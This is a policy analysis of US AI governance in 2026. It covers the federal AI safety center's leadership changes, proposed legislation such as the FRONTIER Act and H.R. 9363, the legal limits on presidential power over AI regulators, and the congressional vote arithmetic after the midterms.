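- **April:** The Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, to run the Center, then replaced him with Chris Fall. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported that this happened while Burns was still being brought on board. Transformer reported that the White House removed him after four days, partly because of its hostility toward Anthropic.
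- **May:** Commerce announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, as described in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Later that month it removed the web page about them without giving a reason.
- **June:** Officials told the Center to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out Trump's June order, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.
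- **July:** Fall resigned after three months. A Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that his appointment was always meant to be temporary. Arvind Raman, who had become NIST's director three weeks earlier, took over as acting director.

The Center also had little say in the largest AI decision of the year, when Commerce forced Anthropic's model offline in June. Its staff appear to have tested the model days earlier, and Fall received a briefing on its capabilities, but Transformer concluded that these evaluations hardly affected the outcome. It attributed the decision to a contest for influence among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* reports that when the White House announced Gold Eagle, its clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities, it didn't name the Center among the agencies developing the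 project.

On November 8 the Associated Press reported that officials at the Center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The article, published by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), did not name the office and attributed the account to two former government officials who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. It also reported that the Center still had no permanent leader, although Commerce had promised one within weeks of Fall's departure, and that it had stopped publishing its research. Members of Congress had started asking in August why the reports had stopped.

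The White House didn't answer the news agency's specific questions about the Center. It replied in a statement that Trump had established the SI Force, had asked his council of science advisers for a report on risks, and would ensure continued American leadership. It neither confirmed nor denied the new reporting arrangement, and it didn't explain why publication had ended.

Critics fear that political officials could change or suppress findings that embarrass an AI company. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wanted "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" to do this work. Others told the Associated Press that contact with the White House could bring the Center more attention and perhaps more money. The British institute is some evidence for their view. Its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI, and according to Transformer, the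 institute had more influence across government than the Center, although neither has regulatory powers.

The British case suggests that closeness to political leaders is harmful only when outsiders can't tell whether those leaders changed a result. Companies publish some of the British institute's findings when they release a model, so the public can learn about a serious flaw even if ministers would prefer silence. The Center's reports could have served the same purpose, and losing them may matter more than who receives its staff's memos. The evidence for the reporting arrangement is also weaker than the rest because it depends on two anonymous sources, whereas the lack of a permanent director is public knowledge.

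H.R. 9363 would help only a little. It would make it harder for a president to abolish the Center, and it would guarantee the director a place in White House discussions. But the Commerce Secretary would still choose the director, and the posted text doesn't limit the Secretary's power to fire them. The director "may" publish evaluations but wouldn't be required to.

### Codification as a bargaining chip

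Codifying the Center is popular, so sponsors of bills that are harder to pass have a reason to include it. DLA Piper noted that Obernolte and Trahan's June draft incorporated text from the Senate's codification bill. The draft also authorized $100 million a year for the Center and contained the three-year override of state laws. A Democrat who wanted a well-funded Center would have had to accept the override to get it.

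Many Democrats refused, including Foushee, who co-chairs the House Democratic commission that rejected the draft as a basis for talks, as Kelley reported. Two weeks later she became an original sponsor of the separate codification bill, and she voted in committee on amendments to improve it. Her two decisions are the clearest evidence that Democrats objected to preemption and not to the Center. Once Obernolte separated the two subjects, he won the committee's unanimous support within three weeks of releasing the draft.

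Sponsors of a broad bill might still prefer to keep the subjects together. If Congress passes the popular part alone, its members can tell voters they have acted on AI and may see less need to vote on audits or state laws. Supporters of separate bills can answer that the Center's problems are urgent, and that a lawmaker who won't accept preemption for the Center's sake in June is unlikely to accept it in January. There is no direct evidence that House leaders have held H.R. 9363 back for a larger deal. They also left the committee's other AI bills waiting, which suggests a crowded calendar or a lack of interest.

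### A center, an under secretary or a Senate-confirmed head

Congress has several designs to choose from. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* describes a stronger version of the Center. The same office's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) describes a new official who would take over the regulatory work.

| Design | Who chooses its head | Power over companies | Money and hiring |
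|---|---|---|---|
| Center in NIST, under H.R. 9363 | The Commerce Secretary | None | $20 million a year; 15 specially paid experts |
| Center elsewhere in Commerce, under the June draft | The Commerce Secretary | Licenses auditors and receives incident reports | $100 million a year, plus fees and special pay |
| Under Secretary for AI Security, under the FRONTIER Act | The Commerce Secretary | Writes rules, licenses auditors and receives incident reports | No authorized sum or special hiring power; very limited fees |
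| Office with a Senate-confirmed head | The president, with the Senate's consent | Whatever Congress gives it | Whatever Congress gives it |

Codifying the Center in NIST would avoid most of the disputes because the Center would need little money, wouldn't regulate anyone and wouldn't override state laws. This is the easiest design to pass, but the Center would remain about as weak as it is now. A statute might at least help it recruit, because specialists would have less reason to fear that the next Commerce Secretary would close their office.

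The June draft's version would solve the funding problem if Congress appropriated the money it authorized. Fees from auditors and large developers would give the Center some income that didn't depend on yearly spending bills. But the draft tied this version to preemption, so Congress would first have to separate the two, as Obernolte did with the smaller version.

The FRONTIER Act settles the question of power most clearly, because its Under Secretary could write binding rules, but it does little to set up the office. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, observed that the bill creates the position only through a definition and includes no section establishing an office, no money and no authority to hire. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write three sets of rules, and the department would first have to find someone for the job.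 The post argued that using the existing Center would be faster. The bill was new when the post appeared, and its sponsors could add the missing sections without changing its main ideas.

H.R. 9363, the June draft and the FRONTIER Act would all let the person in charge take office without Senate confirmation. The FRONTIER Act would have the Commerce Secretary alone appoint its under secretary, although the Senate confirms most officials with that title. Sanders and Casar's proposed Department of Artificial Intelligence would presumably have a confirmed head, as other departments do, but Congress could also require confirmation for the head of a much smaller office.

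Confirmation would let senators question a nominee in public and demand promises, such as publishing test results. It would also make an episode like Burns's four days less likely, since the White House would have to commit to a candidate before the hearing. But a divided Senate can take months to confirm anyone, and an acting official would run the office until then. Confirmation also has limits. Raman's main job, as director of NIST, already requires it, yet the White House reportedly made its request while he was acting head of the Center. The president can usually fire a confirmed official as easily as an unconfirmed one.

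In the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), Nicholas Garcia and Siegel Singh doubted that any government office can be fully independent now, arguing that recent Supreme Court decisions, *Loper Bright* and *Slaughter*, have weakened agencies' expertise and independence. They proposed a federal clearinghouse, funded by companies that opted in, to accredit private auditors and assign them to developers. Because a developer wouldn't choose its own auditor, the auditor would have less reason to please it. However, the clearinghouse would reduce companies' influence more than the president's, since the government would still oversee it.

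Congress could combine these designs by giving the Under Secretary the June draft's money and hiring powers and keeping the Center as the technical staff that tests models. The Center could continue working with companies voluntarily while another office enforced the rules, though the two would need clear limits on what they could share. Congress could also require the director to publish a summary of every evaluation, with exceptions for classified details and trade secrets. That requirement would cost little and would work in any of the four designs.

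## How far a statute binds the president

Every AI regulator now proposed in Congress would sit in a department that the president runs. The three newest frontier bills would all place the regulator in the Commerce Department, as Hashim and colleagues noted. A president who disliked the law couldn't repeal it alone, but could decline to enforce it, withhold its funding, fire the people in charge or act under some other power. How well a statute prevents these actions depends on its wording and on how courts divide power between Congress and the president.

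### The steel case

In April 1952, during the Korean War, steelworkers were about to strike. President Truman ordered his Commerce Secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. The companies sued, and the Supreme Court ruled against Truman because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him the power to seize the mills, according to the National Constitution Center's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer (Steel Seizure Case)*.

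Judges now rely less on the majority's opinion than on a separate one by Justice Robert Jackson, who had been Franklin Roosevelt's attorney general. Jackson, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Company v. Sawyer*, admitted that advising a president had probably shaped his views more than the usual legal sources had. He sorted presidential actions into three categories, which the Robert H. Jackson Center's *The Three-Part Framework, Jackson's Youngstown Opinion* summarizes:

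1. **With Congress.** If Congress has authorized the action, expressly or by implication, the president's authority is at its maximum.
2. **Without Congress.** If Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, the president acts in a "zone of twilight" where both branches may have authority.
3. **Against Congress.** If the action conflicts with what Congress wants, the president's power is "at its lowest ebb".

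The second category helps explain AI policy since 2025. Jackson wrote that "congressional inertia, indifference or quiescence" may in practice invite a president to act alone (Teaching American History, *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*). He expected such cases to depend more on events than on legal theory. Congress has said almost nothing about whether the government may stop the release of an AI model, so a president who tries to stop one today can at least argue that no law forbids it.

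In the third category, a president has only the powers that the Constitution gives the office, minus any that it gives Congress over the same subject. Jackson put the steel seizure there because Congress had passed three laws on when the government could take over private property, and Truman hadn't followed any of them. One was the Defense Production Act, which Biden later used for his AI order.

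Trump's June 2026 order raises few of these problems, because companies can refuse what it asks. The export controls on Fable 5 were compulsory, so the Commerce Department needed a statute. It claimed that the 2018 export control law put its action in the first category. If Congress passed a law on when officials may stop a model, a president who ignored its terms would move to the third category, even if nobody had previously questioned the power.

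Courts occasionally let a president disregard a statute. In *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015), the Supreme Court did so for a law about the passports of Americans born in Jerusalem, because the Constitution gives the president alone the power to recognize foreign governments. A president might similarly claim that stopping a dangerous model falls under the powers of the commander in chief. That argument would be weak for a commercial product, since the Constitution gives Congress power over interstate and foreign commerce. The FRONTIER Act seems written with this dispute in mind, because its definitions repeatedly use the words "interstate or foreign commerce".

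### What Congress can lock in

This table lists several ways Congress can constrain a president. The first three lock in an existing policy, and the last three can override one.

| What Congress does | What the president can't do alone | What the president still controls |
|---|---|---|
| Names an office | Abolish or rename it | Who runs it and how hard it works |
| Gives officials a duty | Cancel the duty | Much of the content, and often the timing |
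| Authorizes money | Claim that the program has no legal basis | Budget requests and the pace of spending |
| Prohibits an action | Take that action | Other ways of reaching the same goal |
| Makes one procedure exclusive | Use a different power for the same purpose | Which purpose to cite |
| Lets people sue | Have the last word on what is legal | What happens before a court rules |

The substitute text of H.R. 9363 that the House Science Committee (2026) adopted in June uses the first method by writing the Center's name into law. The Center was renamed twice in under two years, and the bill would make at least its name more secure. But a president who disliked the Center's work could still appoint a director who would do very little.

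The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 is an example of Congress locking in a president's policy. In February 2019, Trump signed an order telling agencies to favor AI research, share government data and computing power, help set technical standards and train workers. Congress put much of that order into the act, which it attached to the annual defense bill. Trump vetoed the defense bill over unrelated provisions, but Congress overrode him on January 1, 2021, and the act became law.

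Biden took office 19 days later. He could have revoked the 2019 order on his own but not the act, which his administration carried out. In January 2023 NIST published the voluntary framework for managing AI risks that the act required. In its AI Action Plan, the Trump administration later told NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, diversity and climate change. The duty to have a framework outlasted two changes of president, but the White House still decided much of its content. The act is a fairly easy test of whether a statute lasts, though, because neither party wanted to end federal AI research.

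The AI in Government Act, enacted in December 2020, gave the White House budget office 270 days to issue guidance on how federal agencies use AI and required updates every two years for a decade. The office issued the guidance in March 2024, about two and a half years late, and faced no penalty.

Ten weeks after Trump ordered a revision in January 2025, the Office of Management and Budget replaced Biden's guidance with its own. The new version kept a chief AI officer in each major agency, public lists of how agencies use AI, and extra checks on risky uses. It merged Biden's separate categories for AI that affects people's rights and their safety into a single "high-impact" category, and it dropped most of the material on equity. Biden's reporting duty for frontier developers, which had no AI statute behind it, disappeared. If Congress wants particular safeguards to survive, it has to write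 them into law, because a statute that only requires guidance lets the next president decide what the guidance says.

Prohibitions can block a policy more completely. In January 2009 Barack Obama ordered the closure of the Guantánamo Bay prison within a year. Congress then barred the government from spending money to move detainees to the United States and renewed the ban every year. The prison was still open when he left office. But Obama needed money to carry out his plan, while an official who wants to stop an AI model may only need to send a letter, which a spending ban would do little to prevent.

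Congress can also let people sue after a legal duty alone has failed. A 2025 law ordered the Justice Department to release its files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. On December 1, 2026, the House voted 419–4 to let people sue the department over certain redactions, according to News From The States' *Trump's DOJ could be sued over handling of Epstein files* (2026). Members of both parties evidently thought the duty wasn't enough without court review.

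### How FRONTIER's emergency orders would work

The July version of the FRONTIER Act would combine a new power with an exclusive procedure and court review. Under section 8 of the U.S. House of Representatives text, the Commerce Secretary would have to follow these steps:

1. **Provisional order.** The Secretary makes a preliminary determination that a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the Secretary explains in writing why there is no time. The order takes effect when the developer receives it.
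2. **Hearing.** The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary must hold it and decide within 30 days of the request. The Secretary must also hand over all the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supports it.
3. **Expiry.** The provisional order lapses after 45 days, or seven days after the hearing decision if that comes sooner. The Secretary can't issue another one against the same conduct without materially different facts.
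4. **Final order.** Before the provisional order lapses, the Secretary can replace it with a final one, which needs a written finding with facts and reasons. It lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it any number of times, but each renewal needs a new finding based on current facts.
5. **Court review.** The developer can challenge a final order only in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., which must set a schedule within ten days. The order stays in force meanwhile unless the court suspends it.

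Congress would get a copy of each order within three days. The Secretary would have to lift an order once the developer had met its conditions or the danger had passed. If a developer asked for an order to be lifted, the Secretary would have 14 days to respond. An order could restrict only certain users or uses. By default, it would also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, so a developer couldn't avoid an order by retraining the model under a new name.

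Suppose a developer receives a provisional order on March 1 and asks for a hearing on March 11. The Secretary rules against the developer on April 10. The provisional order would lapse on April 15, leaving the Secretary five days to issue a final order. A final order issued on April 15 would run until July 14, so the model could stay offline for 135 days before the Secretary had to make a second full finding. If the developer had asked for its hearing on March 1 and waited the full 30 days for a decision, the provisional order would have lapsed on April 7 instead.

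No court could review the provisional order before a final one replaced it, except to hear a claim that the law itself was unconstitutional. If the Secretary let the provisional order lapse, no court would ever decide whether the evidence had justified it. The controls on Fable 5 lasted 18 days, which could fall entirely within the provisional stage. The bill would then have given Anthropic a hearing and a look at the evidence, but no ordinary court challenge.

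The burden of proof also protects developers less than it appears to. The Secretary bears it at the hearing, but the Secretary, or a hearing officer the Secretary chooses, also decides the case. In court the developer would have to show that the final order was "arbitrary, capricious" or otherwise unlawful, a standard under which judges usually defer to an agency's technical judgment. The bill doesn't define "adequate evidence". Federal contracting rules use the same phrase for suspending a contractor and define it as enough information to support a reasonable belief, a fairly low bar. Even so, officials would have to give the developer written reasons, which no law clearly required in June.

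### The exclusivity clause

Section 8 would also limit existing presidential powers. It would be the "exclusive means" by which any federal official, "including the President", could restrict a frontier model on the ground that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. An action that broke this rule would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue to stop it. Naming the president helps ensure that the limit applies to the office, because the Supreme Court has been reluctant to read a general law about agencies as covering the president.

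Congress tried an exclusivity clause before, in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, which required warrants from a special court for certain wiretaps. After the September 11 attacks in 2001, President George W. Bush secretly let the NSA monitor some international calls without those warrants. When the program became public in 2005, his Justice Department argued that Congress had implicitly permitted it by authorizing military force against the attackers. Congress responded in 2008 by requiring that any further exception be expressly authorized by statute. The FRONTIER Act includes a similar safeguard from the start. No other law would authorize such a restriction unless it "expressly refers to this section".

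Courts also went years without issuing a final ruling on the wiretapping program. In 2007 an appeals court dismissed a leading challenge because the plaintiffs couldn't prove that the NSA had monitored them. A developer ordered to shut down its model could easily prove that the order affected it.

The clause's weak point is the phrase "on the ground that". Suppose the FRONTIER Act is law, and Northgate, the hypothetical developer with $8 billion in revenue, releases a model that is very good at finding flaws in power-grid software. The president wants it offline and tells the Commerce Department to use export controls, as it did with Fable.

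If the department's letter warns that the model could cause a deadly blackout within days, the clause applies. Northgate can ask the Washington court to block the letter and would probably win. But the Secretary could issue a provisional order the same afternoon, and the model would go offline anyway. Northgate would gain a hearing, access to the evidence and a 45-day limit.

Suppose instead the letter says that Chinese military intelligence might use the model to study American networks. Such spying need not kill anyone or destroy property, so the letter's stated ground is not catastrophic risk. The clause would still cover the letter if catastrophic risk was "in substantial part" the reason for it, but Northgate would have to prove that from emails, public statements or the timing. It would need that proof just to get a hearing in court, because the 2018 export control law exempts the department's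 decisions from the usual judicial review of agencies.

Two Supreme Court decisions suggest how hard such proof might be. In 2019 the Court rejected the Commerce Secretary's reason for adding a citizenship question to the census because the record showed it was contrived. A year earlier, it had upheld Trump's ban on travel from several mostly Muslim countries, accepting his national security reason despite his earlier statements about Muslims. A letter about foreign spying would look more like the travel ban case, so Northgate would probably lose unless officials had been careless about what they wrote down.

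| Reason the president gives | Would the clause stop export controls? |
|---|---|
| The model could cause a deadly blackout within days | Yes |
| Foreign spies could use the model | Probably not, unless the developer proves another motive |
| The model could become catastrophic in a year or two | No, because the danger isn't imminent |
| The model could cause $400 million in damage | No, because the harm falls below the bill's $1 billion threshold |

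In the last two rows, officials would have more freedom to use export controls against a smaller or more distant danger than against an imminent catastrophe. The export law would still have to cover the action. Congress could close the gap by extending the clause to any restriction based on what a model can do, but this could also block ordinary export controls, such as a ban on sending a model's weights to a foreign army.

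Presidents do switch to other powers when they lose one. In February 2026 the Supreme Court held that a 1977 emergency powers law didn't authorize Trump's tariffs, and he announced new tariffs under a different trade law the same day. That law capped the rate and limited the tariffs to 150 days unless Congress extended them, so the ruling still left him with a narrower power. FRONTIER's clause would probably have a similar effect, forcing a president to rely on a narrower power or on a legal argument that is harder to defend.

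The clause might also weaken the voluntary pre-release review. Companies have cooperated partly because they fear export controls, as Kessler's testimony in July made clear. If officials could no longer use those controls against an imminent catastrophe, some developers might feel freer to refuse a request to delay a release. But the emergency order would give officials a new threat, with a clearer legal basis.

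### Declining to enforce the law

The TikTok law is the clearest recent case of a president setting aside a statute. In April 2024 Congress required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app's American business or have the app banned from app stores. Companies that kept carrying it risked penalties of up to $5,000 per user. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law on January 17, 2025, two days before the deadline.

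On January 20, 2025, Trump told the attorney general not to enforce the TikTok law for 75 days. He extended that instruction four times, though the law allowed only one extension, of up to 90 days, under conditions he hadn't met. The Justice Department also wrote to companies such as Apple and Google to assure them that they weren't breaking the law. A sale closed in January 2026, a year late. Only the attorney general could bring cases against the companies, and courts generally won't order an agency to start an enforcement case, so nobody else had an easy way to get the law enforced.

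Under the FRONTIER Act, state attorneys general who opted in could sue over most of the reporting and audit duties, so a president couldn't suspend those duties simply by telling the Justice Department to do nothing. But a federal case over the same violations would block new state cases and pause any already under way. A paused case could resume only if the federal case ended without a binding decision on the merits. An administration friendly to a developer could therefore sue first and accept a small settlement, and the developer would then argue that the settlement had ended the states' case too. Congress could prevent this by letting states object to such settlements.

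States would have no role in emergency orders. Under the bill, the Secretary "may" issue one, so if the Secretary doubted the danger, nobody could force them to act.

### Leaving money unspent

A president can also weaken an office by not spending its money. The Impoundment Control Act of 1974 requires the president to ask Congress before canceling funds it has appropriated. The president can hold the money for 45 days of congressional session while Congress considers the request, and must release it if Congress doesn't agree.

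In late August 2025 Trump asked to cancel about $4.9 billion in foreign aid. The money was due to expire on September 30, before the 45 days could run out, so withholding it would have the same effect as canceling it. The Supreme Court let the administration withhold about $4 billion while the case continued and indicated that private groups probably couldn't sue to enforce the 1974 act. The head of the Government Accountability Office can sue, but has hardly ever done so.

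An AI office would be an easy target. H.R. 9363 would authorize $20 million a year for the Center, which is less than half a percent of the foreign aid that Trump withheld, and fewer people would notice if the Center lost its money. Congress can make the tactic harder by keeping appropriated money available for several years, so that a president can't just wait for it to expire.

### Firing officials and leaving posts empty

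Congress used to protect some regulators by letting presidents fire them only for reasons such as neglect of duty. The Supreme Court upheld this protection for the Federal Trade Commission in 1935 but has since cut it back. In *Seila Law* (2020), it held that Congress couldn't give the same protection to the single director of a powerful consumer agency.

In March 2025 Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the Federal Trade Commission, without citing any of the reasons for removal listed in the statute. The Supreme Court let him keep her out of office while it considered the case, *Trump v. Slaughter*. Garcia and Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists count the case among the decisions that have weakened agencies' independence. The Court has suggested that the Federal Reserve might be an exception because of its unusual structure and history, but an AI regulator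 would find it hard to claim the same.

*Seila Law* matters most for the current AI bills because they put one person in charge of the new office instead of a commission. Courts would probably strike down a clause protecting that person from dismissal if the job included writing rules and punishing companies. Congress could more easily protect someone whose job was purely technical, such as running tests and reporting the results.

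The FRONTIER Act doesn't try to make its Under Secretary for AI Security independent. The position also lacks Senate confirmation, which *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* attributes to a quirk of drafting, and this makes independence harder to add later. The Constitution requires Senate confirmation for the most senior officials, so an under secretary without it has to remain under the Commerce Secretary's supervision.

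The Commerce Secretary would also have the final say on emergency orders and would only have to consult the Under Secretary. The bill gives this power to the Secretary, not the president, but a president could fire a Secretary who refused to issue or lift an order.

A president can get a similar result by appointing nobody. The Federal Election Commission needs four members to open an investigation, and in 2025 it lost its quorum after members left and Trump fired another. Under the FRONTIER Act, an empty post would affect some duties much more than others:

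- **Duties that start by themselves.** Large developers would have to publish a safety framework and arrange a yearly audit within a year of the bill becoming law, whether or not Commerce had written any rules.
- **Duties that need an official.** Very large developers would have to hire a licensed auditor only after Commerce had issued the first license. If it never issued one, this duty would never begin.

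Because the bill sets a deadline for the licensing rules, someone could sue to make the department write them. But a court couldn't write the rules itself, and it would probably give officials more time before punishing them. The more a law depends on officials to start it, the easier it is for a president to stall. Congress could add a fallback, such as requiring very large developers to hire an unlicensed outside auditor if no license existed after a year.

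### Loper Bright and the limits of agency rules

Even a president who supported the law might struggle to extend it. For 40 years, judges accepted an agency's interpretation of an unclear statute if it was reasonable, under a doctrine called *Chevron* deference. The Supreme Court ended this in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges now decide for themselves what a statute means, although they may still consider the agency's view.

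In that case, a Commerce Department agency had required herring boats to carry observers who checked their catch, and to pay the observers' wages. The law clearly allowed observers but didn't specify whether these boats had to pay for them. An AI developer could similarly object to an auditing rule that went further than the words of the statute it was based on.

Bullock saw this problem in the June draft, which didn't clearly require developers to act on an auditor's recommendations. The Center might have tried to add that duty through its general power to write rules, but courts have recently been skeptical of agencies that read their powers so broadly. He thought Congress should write the duty into the bill.

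The July bill might sometimes require a developer to follow an auditor's advice, but its wording is unclear. It tells the Under Secretary to write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license". The phrase could apply to developers, but it appears in a list of rules for licensing auditors, and only auditors have licenses, so a developer could argue that it concerns auditors' mistakes. Before 2024 a court would probably have accepted the department's reading if it was reasonable, but now a judge would decide which reading is correct. The summary from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan also describes the bill's rulemaking power as "narrow", and a developer's lawyers could quote that description.

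Congress can still give an agency broad discretion after *Loper Bright*, as long as it does so clearly. The bill explicitly tells the Under Secretary to set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, and a court would probably let the official decide, within reason, what those requirements should be. The decision does make it harder for an administration to stretch an old law to cover AI, because it can expect less deference from courts than before. Export controls remain partly protected because they are exempt from ordinary court review.

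### Rules that age badly

A statute that binds the president also commits the country to rules based on what Congress knew when it passed the law, and Congress can leave those rules in place after they are outdated, even when almost nobody defends them. For example, a 1986 law let investigators obtain stored emails more than 180 days old without a search warrant, because few people kept messages that long at the time. Storage later became cheap, and people began keeping emails for years. In 2016 the House voted 419–0 to require warrants for stored emails of any age, but the Senate never passed the bill.

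AI changes much faster than email did, so Bullock worries about locking in a framework from 2026. Executive orders avoid this problem because a president can replace them at once, but that also makes them hard to plan around. Biden's AI order lasted less than 15 months, which is hardly long enough to set up a testing program and hire people to run it.

One common answer is a sunset, a date on which a law or part of it expires unless Congress renews it. The main proposals and laws differ widely:

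| Law or bill | What expires | When |
|---|---|---|
| National AI Initiative Act of 2020 | The research initiative | After ten years |
| H.R. 9363 | The Center's legal basis | After five years |
| Great American AI Act, draft | The override of state laws and the main frontier duties | After three years |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Nothing | No date |

A sunset forces Congress to return to the subject, as Trahan wanted, and gives opponents of preemption some reassurance. That reassurance is probably why Roll Call put the three-year limit in its headline about the June draft. But useful protections can also lapse by accident. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies from lawsuits when they share information about cyberattacks, expired at the end of September 2025 during a dispute over government funding. Congress revived it only in November, for a few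 months at a time. The June draft included a section to renew it.

A sunset also gives back to the president some of the power that the statute took away. A president who dislikes a permanent law needs Congress to repeal it, but if the law is due to expire, the president can veto the renewal, and supporters then need two-thirds of both chambers to save it. A three-year sunset on a law passed in early 2027 would fall in early 2030, when the next president could end the law by vetoing its renewal.

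For this reason, Congress would do better to put expiry dates only on the parts most likely to age. The override of state laws could expire, because the states would then regain their powers and companies would have a strong reason to support renewal. Technical thresholds could expire too. The office, the duty to report incidents and the limits on emergency orders depend less on current technology, and they are the parts a hostile president would most want to lapse.

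Congress can also set the goals in a statute and let an agency update the details through rulemaking. Under the FRONTIER Act, every safety framework would have to cover certain subjects, such as how a developer protects its model weights. The Under Secretary would set more detailed minimum requirements and review them every year. A later administration could weaken those requirements, but it couldn't drop a subject that the statute lists.

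An agency would also have to give reasons for changing a rule. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down the Reagan administration's repeal of a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in cars, because officials hadn't given adequate reasons. An agency can still weaken a rule if it explains why, so rulemaking requirements are more likely to delay a president than to stop one.

The bill lacks this flexibility on its computing threshold, which the Under Secretary can raise but not lower. The Under Secretary must review the threshold at least every two years and consider advances in algorithms, which are a reason to lower it. Allowing changes in either direction, with public notice and reasons, would fix this while still limiting the president's discretion.

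## The votes and the calendar

The 119th Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and the next one will have Democratic majorities in both chambers. The outgoing Congress can still pass the annual defense bill, which now includes new limits on chip exports, but it will probably not pass a law on frontier developers. From January, Democrats will have enough votes to pass an AI bill in the House on their own, and they will need only four Republicans to end debate in the Senate. For the bill to become law, they will also need Trump's signature or many more Republican votes to override his veto.

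### Chip controls in the defense bill

Cooper and Burke (2026) report in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* that by mid-October the full House had passed its version of the 2027 defense bill, while only the Armed Services Committee had approved the Senate's version. The House version lacked the chip export controls that a Senate amendment would add. Tiahrt (2026), a former Republican representative from Kansas, argued in the column *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* that Congress should leave such controls out because they would harm the American AI chip industry.

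Supporters of the controls appear to have won. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported on December 8 that the House text now included three export control bills and that Congress was on track to pass them within days:

- **AI Overwatch Act.** As introduced, it would let Congress review and block sales of advanced AI chips to China, much as it can with major arms sales.
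- **Chip Security Act.** As introduced, it would require exported AI chips to have some way of confirming where they are.
- **Match Act.** It would limit exports of the machines that make chips. The South Korean newspaper Busan Ilbo's *美 국방수권법안에 반도체 3법… 삼성·SK 기존 중국공장 예외* (2026) reported an exemption for factories that foreign companies already run in China.

The AI Overwatch Act would limit the president's power to allow chip sales to China, which Trump used in December 2025 when he said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chips there. Under the bill as introduced, Congress would have time to object to such a sale, but the president could veto its objection, and overriding the veto would take a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

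Anger at Nvidia probably helped the chip bills. In the first week of December, members of both parties questioned its chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chips allegedly diverted to China through a customer called Megaspeed, as Hashim and colleagues reported. Huang said he hadn't known about it. No comparable scandal has helped the frontier AI bills, and their subject divides the parties more than China does.

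The defense bill can include unrelated measures. The version dated December 8, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), has nine divisions, including one on water projects and another on forests. But neither report on the chip controls mentions preemption or safety duties for AI developers. If the bill passes, Congress will have made a binding AI law that regulates hardware sales but not the models themselves.

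### The safety bill that stalled

The best hope for a safety law in 2026 was a bill that Ted Cruz, Majority Leader John Thune and the Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating in the Senate. People who spoke to Gold (2026) for *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* called it the only option with a chance of passing before 2027. No other bill had the support of both Thune, who controls the Senate floor, and Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee.

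Less than three weeks later, the talks had stalled. In *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, Everett and Gold (2026) quoted Cruz as saying that the two sides had no agreement and that any committee vote would have to wait for the "lame duck" session between the election and the new Congress. No such vote is known to have taken place by early December.

Even if the senators reached a deal, Speaker Mike Johnson would control the House floor until January. In September he told CNN that Congress should "not smother American innovation", Solender reported.

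Trump could also block a bill passed late in the year by doing nothing. He has ten days, excluding Sundays, to act on a bill. If Congress adjourns before the ten days are up and he hasn't signed it, the bill dies. This is called a pocket veto, and Congress can't override it. For a bill that reached him on December 22, the ten days would end on January 2, just before this Congress does, so he could pocket veto any bill that arrived later.

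### What lapses in January

The July version of the FRONTIER Act, the Hawley–Blumenthal testing bill, the MONITOR Act, the Sanders–Casar ban and both bills to codify the Center will expire if they haven't become law. The same is true of the other bills that the House Science Committee approved in June, and of a bill from Ted Lieu and the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran that would require AI companies to build in a "kill switch" that people can use. The SAFE AI Act can't expire because its sponsors have released it only as a draft.

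Sponsors can reintroduce the same text on the first day of the new Congress, so the newest bills lose little. Schiff introduced MONITOR only a month before the deadline and can hardly have expected it to pass by then. The codification bill loses more, because the committee's 29–0 vote won't carry over. A committee with new members and a new chair will have to approve it again.

### The arithmetic after the midterms

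Democrats won both chambers of Congress on November 3. St. George (2026), in *Washington faces new reality after Democratic wave victory*, described the result as a major challenge to Trump's agenda. Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats, including two held by independents who caucus with them, and Republicans will hold 44. As of December 5, Democrats had won 260 House seats and Republicans 173, with two undecided.

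The table assumes that every seat is filled, every member votes and every Democrat supports the bill.

| Step | Votes needed | Democratic votes | Republican votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass a bill in the House | 218 | 260 to 262 | 0 |
| Pass it under suspension of the rules | 290 | 260 to 262 | 28 to 30 |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 260 to 262 | 28 to 30 |
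| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |

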